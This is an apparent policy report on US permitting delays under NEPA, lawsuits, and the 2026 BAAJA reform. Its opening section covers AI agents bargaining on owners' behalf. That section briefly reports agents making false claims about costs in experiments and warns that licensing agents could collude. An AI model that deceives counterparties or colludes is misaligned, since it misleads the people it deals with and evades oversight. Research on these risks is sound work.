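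*The Coasean Singularity?*, a chapter by Shahidi, Rusak and three other economists, is more cautious about the effects. The economists expect agents to make it easier to learn prices, write contracts and check compliance. An agent can also run many negotiations at once and keep them going for months, because its time costs so little. This patience could help or hinder a deal. People often settle because they are tired of arguing, and a holdout with a tireless agent can keep waiting. When AI lets people apply for jobs with almost no effort, employers receive more applications than they can sort, and the same could happen to a permit office if objections became as easy to write. The economists leave the net effect on welfare as an empirical question.

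Experiments so far show that AI agents often fail to agree. In *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (2026), AI agents controlling vehicles bargained 1,080 times and reached agreement in 750 cases, or 69.4%. Agreement was generally more common when the agents were told to be fair than when both had aggressive aims. Every failed negotiation included an escalating conflict, compared with 2.7% of the successful ones. The experimenters set the agents' objectives, so the failure rate is weak evidence of how agents would behave with goals set by real owners, though those owners might well prefer an aggressive agent.

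Some failures come from poor bargaining skill. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) found that agents worked out what the other side wanted but didn't reliably use it to get better terms, and that the opening offers largely determined the final deal. In *Who Should Know What?* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes tried to accept offers that would have left it worse off, even though it knew its own costs. Better models will probably make fewer of these mistakes. But the same experiments included a false claim about costs, and greater skill may make that kind of tactic more effective.

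The number of parties matters for agents as well. Imas and Krishnan gave each agent one good and a desire for another, then let them barter. Small groups managed to trade, but in groups of 8 to 12, fewer than half of the trades succeeded. A central planner helped slightly, and letting the agents issue IOUs did little. When they set up an exchange with money, every trade succeeded. The result doesn't carry over directly to holdouts, because finding someone who has what you want is a different problem from persuading someone who can block you. But it suggests that even clever agents need someone to set up a market for them.

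Copyright may provide an early test outside the laboratory. AI companies want to train their models on works owned by a huge number of people. Jurcys and Fenwick (2026), in *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance*, count about 280 licensing deals between rights holders and AI companies by April 2026, including one with News Corp reportedly worth more than $250 million. They also cite a tally of 97 American copyright suits against AI companies. Negotiating with a novelist who has two books is rarely worth a lawyer's time, so they propose that AI agents bargain over access and payment on behalf of creators and users.

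Jurcys and Fenwick warn that such agents might miscoordinate, fight or collude, and they want legal and technical supervision to catch all three. Whether collusion does harm depends on whether the buyer needs permission from all the colluders. If the agents of a hundred songwriters agree on a price and an AI company needs only ten of the songwriters, no matter which, the company pays more than it would under competition. If the company needs all hundred, the agreement should lower the total price, as it does when the holders of the green and red parking permits coordinate.

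## How much of the delay in US projects comes from review and lawsuits

Critics and defenders of NEPA often draw opposite conclusions from the same federal records, in large part because they count different projects and define delay differently.

### How long a review takes

Published figures for how long an environmental impact statement (EIS) takes range from about two years to four and a half, and both ends of that range come from the White House Council on Environmental Quality. Its *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2018)* (2020) gives a mean of 4.5 years for 1,276 statements, measured from the public notice that opens an EIS to the agency's final decision on the project. Its *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025) gives a median of 2.2 years for statements issued in 2024, but measures only to the final EIS, which typically comes out about three months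 before the decision.

| Final EIS published | Time from notice to | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–2018 | Final decision | 4.5 years | 3.5 years |
| 2010–2018 | Final EIS | 4.1 years | 3.2 years |
| 2021–2024 | Final decision | 3.8 years | 2.5 years |
| 2021–2024 | Final EIS | Not given | 2.4 years |
| 2024 only | Final EIS | Not given | 2.2 years |

The two headline figures differ by 2.3 years. Using the median instead of the mean accounts for one year of that, and stopping the count at the final EIS accounts for another 0.3. Agencies did get faster over time, but only by the remaining year, which is less than half the headline difference.

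The Council now prefers the median because a few very slow statements, including two that took 21 and 25 years, pull up the mean. The median is the better guide to a typical statement, but the mean is better for measuring total waiting time, since a hundred projects that average 4.5 years wait 450 years between them. A bank deciding whether to lend might care more about long delays, and a quarter of the statements from 2010 to 2018 took more than six years. The slow statements also seem to have improved less, since the median time to a decision fell by 29% between the two periods while the mean fell by only 16%.

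The median could also have fallen because highways made up a smaller share of the later statements, even if no one kind of review got faster. From 2010 to 2018, statements took an average of 7.4 years at the Federal Highway Administration, 3.3 at the Forest Service and 2.7 at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees gas pipelines and hydropower dams. Agencies finished an average of about 140 statements a year in that period and no more than about 105 a year from 2019 to 2024.

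These figures also cover only part of a project's life. Some agencies do a lot of surveying and consultation before they issue the notice, and an agency can shorten its recorded review times by doing more of the work before that point. The Council also doesn't subtract pauses, so if an applicant runs out of money for two years, the recorded review is two years longer.

In 2023 Congress set a two-year limit for completing an EIS. Of the statements finished in 2024, 41% had taken two years or less, up from 24% in 2019, but agencies had begun many of them before the limit existed. The Council on Environmental Quality (2025) told Congress in June that agencies had reported missing their deadlines on 153 environmental assessments and only two EISs during the law's first two years. The low EIS count is weak evidence that agencies are complying, because an EIS begun on the day the law took effect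 would only just have reached its limit, and agencies reported to the Council voluntarily. The count also omits the Interior Department, which led more than a quarter of the statements from 2010 to 2018.

In the newest figures, from September 2026, Zapatka and Landau found that environmental impact statements (EISs) for low-carbon energy and power lines took a median of 2.75 years from start to decision. The median for solar projects alone was 1.75 years. Solar projects that needed only an environmental assessment took a year. An EIS that built on an earlier study of a whole program or region took 593 days, compared with 1,087 for an ordinary one. That comparison leaves out time spent on the earlier study and relies on few cases, because many of the documents lack usable dates.

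### How often opponents sue, and for how long

Ruple and Race, in *Measuring the NEPA Litigation Burden*, found that only about one NEPA decision in 450 ended up in court. Bennon and Wilson (2023), in *NEPA Litigation Over Large Energy and Transport Infrastructure Projects*, searched legal databases for suits against 355 large projects that had a final EIS between 2010 and 2018. They found suits against 100 of the projects (28%), 89 of which involved a NEPA claim. The rates differ because Ruple and Race counted every kind of NEPA decision, and nearly all of those are categorical exclusions for minor actions. Bennon and Wilson's figure is therefore more useful for questions about large projects such as railways and power lines.

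| Type of project | Number studied | Average length of review | Share that faced a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 22 | 2.4 years | 64% |
| Pipelines | 18 | 2.1 years | About half |
| Light rail | 16 | 5.1 years | 50% |
| Wind | 13 | 3.6 years | 38% |
| Power lines | 42 | 3.8 years | 31% |
| New highways | 31 | 9.6 years | 26% |
| Highway improvements | 71 | 7.1 years | 20% |

Some of these groups are small, and the solar figure is 14 of 22 projects. Still, opponents sued solar farms, light rail and wind farms more often than highways. Bennon and Wilson find this unsurprising, because people sue over what a project does to the place where they live. A judge then decides whether the agency studied that local harm properly, and doesn't weigh it against the project's climate benefits.

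By the fall of 2022, sponsors had cancelled 14% of the projects, and cancellation was more common among those that had faced a lawsuit. Lawsuits may have caused some of the cancellations, but strong local opposition could also lead to both a lawsuit and a cancellation, and the data are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

The best-known figures on how long suits last come from the Breakthrough Institute, a research group that favors changing NEPA. Its *Understanding NEPA Litigation* covers 387 appeals from 2013 to 2022 and reports an average of 4.2 years between the publication of the environmental study and the end of the appeal. That period is longer than the court case itself because it includes the time before anyone sued. The average also leaves out every suit that ended in the lower court. A follow-up, *The Procedural Hangover*, adds lower-court cases, for a total of more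 than 1,400. The median project spent 1 year and 7 months in court, and 7% spent more than six years there.

If every project that faces a suit loses 1 year and 7 months, the average loss across all solar farms, including those nobody sued, is roughly a year, compared with 2.4 years for their reviews. For new highways, the average loss is about five months, compared with 9.6 years for review. The true loss could be smaller, since a builder may be able to keep working during a suit unless a court forbids it. It could also be larger for energy projects, which had a median of three years between approval and the final ruling, especially if lenders wait for that ruling.

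A forest project in California shows how hard it is to measure the effect of a lawsuit. In 2012 the Forest Service finished its review of the Smokey Project, a plan to thin and burn about 7,000 acres of the Mendocino National Forest so that a wildfire would do less damage. An environmental group sued in 2013 on behalf of the northern spotted owl. In February 2017 a judge ruled that the agency had not studied the owl's habitat closely enough, and stopped the project until it did. The judge lifted the order in March 2018, and the agency won the appeal in June 2019. In 2020 the largest fire in California's history burned the whole site before the work had properly begun.

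The Breakthrough Institute uses the case to show that environmental lawsuits can harm the environment, but accepts that nobody can say how much the thinning would have helped. The court's order was in force for only 13 of those months, though an agency may hold off while a suit is pending. The fire came more than a year after the appeal ended, so the suit doesn't obviously explain the last part of the wait. The judge also found a flaw in the study, so this is a poor example of a frivolous suit.

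### What the agencies' victories mean

Agencies won about 80% of the 387 appeals. In 26% of the rulings in the larger set of cases, the court found a legal flaw and ordered the agency to fix it. The National Association of Environmental Professionals counted 32 appeals decisions in 2025 and reports that agencies won 22 outright, lost 3 and had mixed results in 6. The Breakthrough Institute infers that NEPA suits mostly delay projects that were lawful from the start.

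Eric Biber objects to this inference in Legal Planet's *Another Attempt to Measure NEPA's Impact* (2025), because the cases that reach a ruling are not a representative sample. If an agency's lawyers expect to lose, the agency can settle or redo the study, and the case never counts as a defeat. Bennon and Wilson cite an estimate that about 35% of NEPA suits in the lower courts settle. An agency that settled or redid the study whenever it expected to lose would win nearly all the cases that reached a ruling, even if many of the suits against it had merit.

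Ruple and Race found that environmental groups win more often than other NEPA plaintiffs. One wouldn't expect this if the groups cared only about delay, because opponents who want only to delay a project can gain from filing a case they expect to lose. Ruple and Race also found that agencies do only slightly better in NEPA cases than the government does in other civil suits.

Whether the suits have merit matters less for measuring delay than for deciding who should be allowed to sue, because a lawsuit can hold up a project for three years even if the project wins.

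### What else projects wait for

David Adelman, a law professor at the University of Texas, is the best-known skeptic of the case against NEPA. *Dispelling the Myths of Permitting Reform and Identifying Effective Pathways Forward* (Adelman, Engels and colleagues, 2025) rejects the assumption that federal reviews and permits cause most project delays and failures. *Permitting Reform's False Choice* (Adelman, 2024), an earlier study of energy infrastructure built between 2010 and 2021, found that fewer than 5% of wind and solar projects had needed a comprehensive review or a federal permit of their own. Adelman counted 28 federal environmental suits against wind projects, 8 against solar projects and 14 against power lines over the same period.

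Adelman's count of eight solar suits nationwide is hard to reconcile with the 14 solar projects that Bennon and Wilson found in court. Part of the difference may be that Adelman studied only completed projects, so his study would miss any that a lawsuit ended. Bennon and Wilson studied projects that had finished an EIS, including the nearly one-third of solar projects that developers had cancelled. Adelman's percentages also give a small solar farm the same weight as an enormous one.

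If a developer picks a worse site on private land to avoid federal review, Adelman's study would count the project as unaffected by NEPA. But developers may choose private land simply because it is closer to roads, customers and the grid. Adelman's figures are good evidence that NEPA does not directly delay most wind and solar farms. They are weaker evidence about long power lines, which can seldom avoid federal land in the West.

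The most detailed evidence on causes comes from the Forest Service. In *Evidence-Based Recommendations for Improving National Environmental Policy Act Implementation*, Ruple, Pleune and Heiny studied more than 41,000 of its decisions from 2004 to 2020. In their statistical model, the level of review, the kind of activity, the region and the year the project began together explained only 25% of the variation in how long decisions took. Many categorical exclusions took longer than the median environmental assessment, and many assessments took longer than the median environmental impact statement. Moving a project to a lighter form of review may therefore save less time than people expect.

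Ruple and colleagues attribute much of the delay to small budgets, staff turnover, applicants who are slow to send information, and the requirements of other laws. Money for planning became unpredictable when the Forest Service borrowed from its other programs to fight wildfires. This explanation is plausible, but the model doesn't show it, because it had no measure of staffing or of how much officials feared a lawsuit. The unexplained 75% could reflect either. The evidence for budgets and staffing comes instead from government audits and studies of particular activities, such as land exchanges and oil leases. The blog Noahpinion adds that Forest Service data don't represent clean energy, which is a fair point, since thinning a forest has little in common with financing a wind farm.

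Defenders of NEPA often cite two other findings. The Center for Progressive Reform cites a 2011 report to Congress in which 68% to 84% of delays, depending on the agency, had causes outside NEPA. Those percentages come from a survey of the Defense Department, the Interior Department and the Forest Service, and people who carry out reviews may be reluctant to blame the reviews for delays. The Center also cites a study of the Forest Service in which the two longer kinds of review took about a fifth of the total time planned for a project. That total includes the work itself, which often can't start until the review is over, so a fifth can still be a long delay.

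Ruple and colleagues cite a more surprising result. Designations of habitat for endangered species finished an average of 93 days sooner when they went through NEPA than when they did not. Perhaps the review made officials organize their work better. But designating habitat involves no construction and no developer, so the result may not apply to a railway.

Resources for the Future's *Taking Green Energy Projects to Court* summarizes earlier work on large renewable energy projects that completed NEPA review between 2009 and 2023. Their reviews took less time than the average EIS, and much of their development time fell outside review. A solar developer also has to sign leases, find a buyer for the power, borrow money and wait for the grid operator to study whether the lines can carry the extra electricity. A solar farm on private land needs that grid study even if no federal agency is involved.

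How much a shorter environmental review would help depends on whether the review overlaps with a project's other waits. Suppose the review takes two years and the grid study takes four. If they start together, the developer waits four years, and halving the review saves nothing. If the grid study can't start until the review is done, the developer waits six years, and halving the review saves one year. Adding up the length of each step would suggest a one-year saving in both cases.

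Finishing the review doesn't always get a project out of planning. About one in six of the projects Bennon and Wilson studied was still in planning in the fall of 2022, at least four years after its final EIS. Lawsuits may have held up some of them. Others, such as highways and transit lines that depend on public budgets, may have lacked money.

However, much of this rival explanation is compatible with Fukuyama's argument. Grid studies and Endangered Species Act permits are also required approvals, so a delay can have a cause other than NEPA and still come from the accumulation of approvals. Staff shortages are similar, because a missing official holds up a project only if it needs that official's approval. The evidence from Adelman and Ruple is strong against blaming one statute but much weaker against blaming the number of approvals, although it does suggest that hiring more people to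 process them might help as much as abolishing some.

### Studies written with a judge in mind

The time projects spend in court does not include the work agencies do to avoid lawsuits. A court can fault a study for omitting an impact or alternative, so opponents search drafts for omissions, and agencies protect themselves by studying everything they can. Bennon and Wilson call this "litigation proofing".

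In the summer of 1971, state highway departments drafted 423 impact statements, most with fewer than 15 pages and only six with more than 85. Contentious ones now run to thousands of pages. In a 2010 survey that Bennon and Wilson cite, Forest Service officials often ranked the likelihood of a lawsuit, public controversy and political attention above a project's likely environmental effects when deciding whether it needed an impact statement. Even Ruple and colleagues, who mostly blame budgets and staffing, list fear of lawsuits as a cause of delay and unwieldy documents.

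Bennon and Wilson think the same fear helps explain why energy projects have short reviews and many lawsuits, while highways have long reviews and few lawsuits. A private solar developer loses money with every month of delay, so it may prefer to finish the study quickly and risk a lawsuit. A highway department is spending public money, so it can keep revising. But the pattern has other possible explanations. A new highway is harder to design than a solar farm, and it may have to wait for funding during the review.

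Ruple and Race also found that the more time agencies spent on an EIS, the less likely anyone was to challenge it. Longer studies may leave opponents less to attack, or they may settle real objections before anyone needs to sue. Either way, cutting review time could lead to more lawsuits, as Ruple and Race warn.

If fear of lawsuits lengthens reviews, the earlier estimate of five months in court per new highway understates the delay lawsuits cause. If a quarter of the 9.6-year review were spent guarding against lawsuits, that would add 2.4 years, about six times the time in court. No study has measured the true share. Some of the extra work would be useful, since reviewers preparing for a lawsuit will sometimes find a problem they would have missed in a shorter study.

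### Projects that leave no record

The Council's figures on review length cover only environmental impact statements (EISs) that agencies finished, not those they withdrew. The 2020 report also excludes 118 statements that had not led to a decision. Those took an average of 4.5 years to reach the final EIS, compared with 4.1 for the rest, so including them would make reviews look slightly slower.

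The records also leave out projects that nobody proposed, which is a bigger gap. Suppose ten developers each consider building a power line across federal land. Six decide against it because SunZia took twenty years. The other four have easy routes and finish their reviews in three years. The records would show four three-year reviews and no cancellations, so the system would appear to work well. If the rules became harsher and only the two easiest lines went ahead, the average review time might fall.

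Other biases make review look worse than it is. Agencies prepare an EIS for the projects they expect to do the most damage, and these tend to be large and complicated, with many neighbors. A new airport runway would take years to plan even without environmental law, so comparing such projects with simpler ones can overstate how much time review adds. Opponents are also more likely to sue over a bad plan, so a link between lawsuits and cancellations could partly show that suits stop bad projects. Biber notes that the threat of a suit may also have improved plans that never went to court. Like abandoned power lines, these improvements are hard to observe.

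### Data that would separate the causes

Biber suggests choosing an important category of project, such as power lines, and following every proposal. Researchers would record which ones drop out, what kind of review each receives and how many face a lawsuit. This would replace most of the guesswork about how common lawsuits are. He acknowledges that it would still miss projects that nobody proposed.

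The Council suggests using survival analysis, a statistical method, to account for reviews that are still under way. A list of statements finished in 2024 combines quick ones begun recently with slow ones begun long before. If agencies suddenly start many more reviews, the quick ones finish first and the median review time falls, even though no review has become faster. Survival analysis instead follows all the reviews that began in the same year and estimates what share remain unfinished after one year, two years and so on. A review that has been running for three years counts as having taken at least three years, instead of being left out of the data. The *NEPA EIS Dashboard* (2026) provides the sort of data this method needs, because it lists statements that still had no decision on March 14, 2026.

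Neither approach shows who caused a delay. To determine that, researchers would need agencies to keep a dated log of what each project was waiting for, such as a wildlife survey from the applicant, a reply from another agency or the filling of a vacant post. Agencies have not even consistently recorded when they paused an EIS. With such a log, researchers could count the days when review alone delayed a project, excluding those when it would have been waiting for a grid connection or funding anyway.

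Researchers could measure how much of a study is defensive by comparing similar projects in places with different lawsuit risks. If one regional office loses a major case and its next studies grow longer, while a neighboring office's studies stay the same length, fear of lawsuits is a likely cause. The comparison would be weaker if the court had identified a real gap in the office's work, because filling that gap could also make the studies longer.

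Land-use patterns might offer evidence of projects that developers never proposed. In parts of the West, federal and private parcels alternate in a checkerboard, with similar sunshine and distance to a power line. If developers propose far fewer solar farms on the federal parcels, federal review may be deterring some projects. Researchers would have to account for differences in rent and lease terms, and for developers who chose a neighboring private parcel instead, since those projects weren't lost.

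## What has happened when US approval steps were cut

If accumulated approvals hold projects up, removing some should make projects faster. Americans have tried this several times since 2023, with changes to federal review and, in California, to state review. BAAJA, the permitting law of December 2026, goes further than the earlier attempts. Most of the changes are too recent to show up in finished projects, and they overlap, so if a project is faster in 2028, any of several changes could be the reason.

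### Deadlines and page limits

The Fiscal Responsibility Act of June 2023, mainly a deal to raise the federal debt limit, also amended NEPA. It set deadlines of one year for an environmental assessment and two years for an environmental impact statement (EIS). It also limited assessments to 75 pages, ordinary EISs to 150 and extraordinarily complex ones to 300. An agency can extend its deadline after consulting the applicant, and the applicant can ask a court to set a schedule if the agency misses its deadline. Appendices don't count toward the page limits, so an agency that fears a lawsuit can move material such as wildlife surveys into them and write as much as before.

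*The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026), a letter from legal scholars urging the House to reject BAAJA, argues that the recent reforms were already working. It notes that the median EIS finished in 2024 took 2.2 years, 28% less than in 2020. The 2023 act can't explain much of this improvement. An EIS begun after the act and finished by the end of 2024 took 19 months at most. More than half of the statements finished that year took longer, so agencies must have begun them before the act. Officials may have hurried reviews that were already under way. They had also been under similar limits since 2020, when the first Trump administration set them by regulation.

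A fairer test would compare statements begun in the months before June 2023 with those begun in the months after. Agencies have now had at least three years to finish the ones they began in late 2023, so researchers could make this comparison soon.

### An oil railway in Utah

The Supreme Court's decision in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. The federal rail regulator approved it after an environmental impact statement (EIS) of more than 3,600 pages. An appeals court cancelled the approval, partly because the regulator had not looked closely enough at the extra drilling at one end of the line and the extra refining at the other.

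In May 2025 the Supreme Court reversed that ruling without dissent. *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (Bookbinder, 2026), a memo by an environmental lawyer who opposed the bill, gives the two main holdings. The regulator did not have to study the drilling and refining, and courts owe "substantial deference" to an agency's choice of which effects to study and how well it describes them. The Court added that a gap in a study does not by itself justify cancelling an approval.

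Lower courts had to follow the decision at once, so its effect could appear sooner than that of any deadline, but the first figures don't show it. Agencies won 69% of the appeals that the National Association of Environmental Professionals counted in 2025, compared with about 80% from 2013 to 2022. But the 2025 count includes rulings from before the decision, and mixed results may have been classified differently in the two counts. Win rates are also a poor measure of the decision's effect, because opponents who expect judges to defer to agencies will stop filing their weaker cases, leaving those that are harder for agencies to win.

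The length of new studies would be more informative. If agencies have been writing thousands of pages to protect themselves in court, they should write less once they trust judges to defer to them. Officials may wait to see how the lower courts rule before they risk writing shorter studies.

### The end of the shared rulebook

Since 1978, the White House Council on Environmental Quality had issued regulations on how every federal agency should carry out NEPA. In February 2025 the Council announced that it was withdrawing them, effective that April. NEPA itself stayed in force, and over the following months the large agencies wrote or revised their own procedures.

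The withdrawal removed rules but no required approvals. An agency that reviews a project alone may now find it easier to do a shorter study. But a power line that crosses the land of three agencies is subject to three sets of procedures that no longer share a common base, which could make it harder for the agencies to agree on a joint study. BAAJA moves partway back toward shared procedures. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) of 2026* (2026), a summary of the bill as introduced, the Council is to promote standardized practice across agencies, and each agency must revise its procedures within 180 days. That period ends on June 1, 2027, so many agencies will have rewritten their procedures twice in about two years.

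### City housing in California

At the end of June 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law that exempts most new housing in built-up areas from California's environmental review statute. To qualify, a project must be on a site of no more than 20 acres, fit local planning rules, reach a minimum density and avoid hazardous or environmentally sensitive land. Opponents have no environmental study to challenge when a project is exempt, but they can still argue in court that a project doesn't qualify.

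California removed the review entirely, while Congress only shortened it in 2023, so the state's exemption is the stronger test of Fukuyama's argument. It is also easier to study, because researchers can compare qualifying projects with similar ones that narrowly miss, such as those on 22-acre sites. Any effect should appear first in applications and building permits. Apartment buildings take years to plan and build, so an effect on the number of finished homes is unlikely to be visible before about 2028. By then, interest rates and California's other housing laws will also have affected that number.

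Builders still need the city's permission, and the exemption comes with conditions of the kind Klein and Thompson complain about, including labor standards for buildings taller than 85 feet.

### What BAAJA changes

Two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced BAAJA on September 30, 2026. The Senate passed it by 62 to 33 on November 19, the House accepted the Senate's text by 249 to 176 on December 1, and Trump signed it two days later. Nine weeks is very fast for a 614-page bill, but the effort to remove approvals had taken four years. Senator Joe Manchin demanded a permitting law in 2022 as a condition of voting for the Inflation Reduction Act, according to Heatmap News' *13 Thoughts About the Permitting Reform Law* (2026).

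The table shows the main changes to lawsuits, as described by Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026) and by Bookbinder.

| | Before | Under BAAJA |
|---|---|---|
| Time to sue over a NEPA review | Up to six years in general | 150 days |
| Who may sue | Anyone the decision harms, over any issue that somebody raised in comments | Only people who raised the issue themselves in comments and who allege direct harm |
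| Where the case starts | Usually a district court | A court of appeals |
| What a court may order if the review is flawed | It can cancel the approval or halt construction | It can only send the review back, and the approval stands meanwhile |
| Order to stop work before a ruling | Possible for a likely NEPA violation | Not for a NEPA violation alone |

Inquisitr gives the old time limit for lawsuits as five years, but the general statute that Bookbinder cites allows six. Some projects already had shorter limits. The limit was two years for large projects in a special federal permitting program. For highways, it was set at 180 days in 2005 and cut to 150 days in 2012.

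The experience with highways is therefore a discouraging sign for the new deadline. Between 2010 and 2018, opponents sued over about a quarter of the new highways that Bennon and Wilson studied, and reviews of those highways took an average of 9.6 years. Bookbinder criticizes the bill but doubts that the deadline will matter much, because plaintiffs already try to file quickly and a case that starts in an appeals court needs only a one-page petition.

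The deadline may matter more to banks. It applies to every suit filed since the signing, so according to Joule Post, approvals already more than 150 days old became safe from new NEPA suits that day. A lender that would not finance a project while someone could still sue now has a date after which nobody can sue under NEPA.

Under the rule on who may sue, people can sue an agency only over problems they raised in their own comments. Suppose a rancher tells the agency that a mine will pollute local wells, and a neighbor complains only about trucks. If the agency ignores the wells, the rancher can sue over them but the neighbor can't, even if the neighbor's well is the one polluted. The rule gives agencies a chance to fix a problem before anyone goes to court, which is a reasonable aim. Bookbinder replies that an agency has that chance no matter who raised the problem. Careful opponents will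 probably put every possible objection into their comments, giving agencies more to answer. The rule covers only projects whose comment period falls after December 3, 2026.

The change in what a court may order is more important than either of these. Opponents who win under NEPA can now get a better study but can't stop the project while the agency writes it, so they have lost what had worked as a veto. Bookbinder (2026) complains in *The Managers' Amendment to the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* that an agency could write a two-page EIS for a coal plant and face nothing worse than an order to do more work. He concedes in an earlier memo that judges had already become much more reluctant to cancel permits over a bad study, because the agency usually reaches the same decision again. If he is right, BAAJA does less damage than he fears and saves less time than its supporters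 hope.

Courts keep some power to stop construction. Joule Post describes the law as ending court-ordered shutdowns, which is too broad. Bookbinder reads the introduced bill as still letting a judge halt work over a violation of another statute, such as the Endangered Species Act, if the plaintiff shows a "substantial likelihood" of winning. *Summary of Changes Contained in Substitute Amendment*, by the Democrats on the two responsible Senate committees (ENR and EPW), also mentions a clause that preserves judges' power to issue injunctions. That clause concerns developers who sue the government over lost permits, so it doesn't help a neighbor who objects to a NEPA review.

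The reviews themselves become narrower. According to the Congressional Research Service, the introduced bill exempted more kinds of federal action from NEPA and let agencies combine several categorical exclusions to cover one project. A state or tribal review could replace a federal one if it served the same purpose. Other agencies would have to accept the lead agency's decision about which level of review a project needs, so one decision would replace several, as in a patent pool. Another provision lets an agency ignore research published after it announces a review, which Bookbinder calls "an extremely dangerous precedent". In a two-year review, the agency could disregard a study that appeared in the second month.

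Some of the deadlines come with unusual penalties. Under the bill as introduced, if an agency missed one, the senior career staff responsible would have to spend at least half of their working week on the overdue review, and the head of the agency could not travel more than 25 miles on official business until the review was finished. The secretary of defense was exempt, though the later amendment made clear that the head of the Army Corps of Engineers was not.

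### How much time it could save, and when

Joule Post cites a finding by Resources for the Future that energy projects took 53 months to start operating if somebody challenged them in court and 38 months if nobody did. Opponents challenged nearly a third of the solar projects that had completed an environmental impact statement. If lawsuits caused the whole 15-month gap and BAAJA closed it, all the solar projects in that group, challenged or not, would start operating an average of five months sooner. This is an upper estimate because opponents tend to sue over projects that were difficult anyway.

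For solar power as a whole, the saving would be tiny. Adelman found that fewer than 5% of wind and solar projects needed a comprehensive review or a federal permit of their own. Saving five months on one project in twenty averages out to about a week per project. Very large solar farms might save more, but if BAAJA is to transform solar construction, it would have to do so through its other parts, such as the sections on planning power lines and on the queue of projects waiting to connect to the grid.

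An approval issued on the day of the signing becomes safe from NEPA suits in early May 2027. Agencies have until June 1, 2027, to adopt new procedures, and an EIS begun that summer would be due in the summer of 2029. A fall in review times in 2027 would therefore mostly reflect earlier changes. There may also be a burst of lawsuits about what the act means. The environmental law group Earthjustice warned in its analysis of the Senate amendment (Earthjustice 2026) that judges would have no hearings or committee reports to help them interpret the ambiguous parts.

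Until then, only forecasts are available. The legal scholars say the most-cited modeling projects household savings of $50 to $78 a year, and not until 2040. Bookbinder's figure, from the middle case of the analysis the sponsors relied on, is a 3% cut in the power sector's greenhouse gas emissions in 2040. The administration projects $1.5 trillion in investment, according to Inquisitr. These figures measure different things, but the first two are modest for what Heatmap News calls a new chapter in American energy politics.

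### Supporters and opponents

The Institute for Progress' *How the Permitting Deal Works* (2026) makes the fullest case for the bill. The institute, a Washington think tank, sees NEPA reviews as burdensome and easy to challenge in court, and considers political abuse of permitting a threat to all kinds of infrastructure. ClearPath Action's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (S. 5653)* (2026) gives similar reasons and stresses that a permit should hold once an agency has granted it. Business groups that signed the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Coalition in Support of the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026) emphasized the cost of living. The AFL-CIO and the largest building unions also endorsed the bill, and have an interest in it because their members would do the building.

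Many opponents of the bill liked parts of it. Earthjustice's *Guide to the Impacts of the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026) praises the changes to the power grid as transformative and needed, but objects that the bill puts speed above everything else. In the State Attorneys General's *S. 5653, "Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act"* (2026), nine attorneys general shared the bill's goals for clean energy and costs but thought it intruded on states' rights. By November 9, the coalition had grown to 16 and signed a second letter, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Caution, Work in Progress* (2026).

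One likely reason is the Clean Water Act, which lets a state block a federal permit for a project that would harm its waters. Joule Post reports that a state now needs clear and convincing evidence to do so, and must decide within nine months on certain gas and transmission projects.

Johansson (2026) reports in *BAAJA and Tribal Sovereignty After Enactment* that the law gave tribes more authority to lease their own land, and that some tribal reviews can now replace federal approvals. But the law narrows the historic-preservation reviews in which tribes can comment on projects elsewhere, including ones near sacred sites. In a letter on behalf of 62 organizations, the America the Beautiful for All Coalition (2026) complained that nobody had consulted any tribe about these changes. The coalition blamed delays on understaffed agencies, incomplete applications and failure to involve communities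 early. The Forest Service studies by Ruple and colleagues support the first two explanations, and SunZia's experience supports the third.

More than 120 scholars signed the letter to the House, according to the Center for Progressive Reform's *Legal Scholars Letter to the U.S. House* (2026). They argue that further cuts will save little time and that the bill will do sweeping, permanent damage. These claims are in tension, because a law that barely speeds up construction can't be responsible for many more harmful projects. Both could be true if BAAJA mainly helps gas plants, pipelines and data centers, as the scholars believe, or if it makes the same projects dirtier. Supporters have a similar problem. Agencies already win most NEPA suits, so a law that only spared them from losing would change few outcomes. Supporters therefore have to base their case on the time that even a failed suit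 takes.

### Data centers and the vetoes that remain

Most data centers are on private land, and the approvals their builders need most usually come from a city or county. Voters approved 46 of 47 ballot measures to restrict large data centers in the weeks before the legal scholars wrote their letter. Cutting a federal review doesn't repeal any of these measures.

In *Oppose the Permitting Reform Data Center Power Grab* (2026), 185 organizations argued that the bill would leave communities and states without the means to resist data centers. The claim fits the pipelines that supply the centers better than the buildings, because an interstate pipeline needs federal approval and often a state's certification under the Clean Water Act. The pipelines are still important, since gas-fired capacity in development specifically for data centers grew from about 4 gigawatts in early 2024 to more than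 189, according to the organizations. The legal scholars also think BAAJA could make it easier to build data centers on federal land, where local zoning has less force. If so, some developers may move there to avoid county zoning, just as solar developers may have chosen private land to avoid NEPA.

The parking-lot model suggests another reason why removing one veto can help less than expected. With five permit holders, each charges $20 and a driver pays $100. If the city abolishes one permit, the other four holders can raise their fees to $24 each, so the driver pays $96 and saves only $4 instead of $20. County officials can't sell their approval, but a county can ask for a new fire station, and neighbors can ask for a larger community fund. They may well realize that a data center company can afford to give them more once it no longer has to fear a three-year federal lawsuit.

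### One large veto

On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop issuing new approvals for wind farms on land and at sea while they reviewed their policy. In July the Interior Department began requiring the secretary's office to review dozens of kinds of decisions about wind and solar projects. The administration was adding these sign-offs for energy sources it disliked while withdrawing NEPA's shared rules to speed up construction.

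Interior also stopped construction on wind farms that already had permits. It halted Empire Wind, off New York, in April 2025 and Revolution Wind, off Rhode Island, in August, when Revolution Wind was about 80% complete. The administration let work on Empire Wind resume after a month, and a judge let work on Revolution Wind resume a month after it was halted. In December 2025 a federal judge in Massachusetts struck down the general freeze on approvals, in a case brought by 17 states and the District of Columbia.

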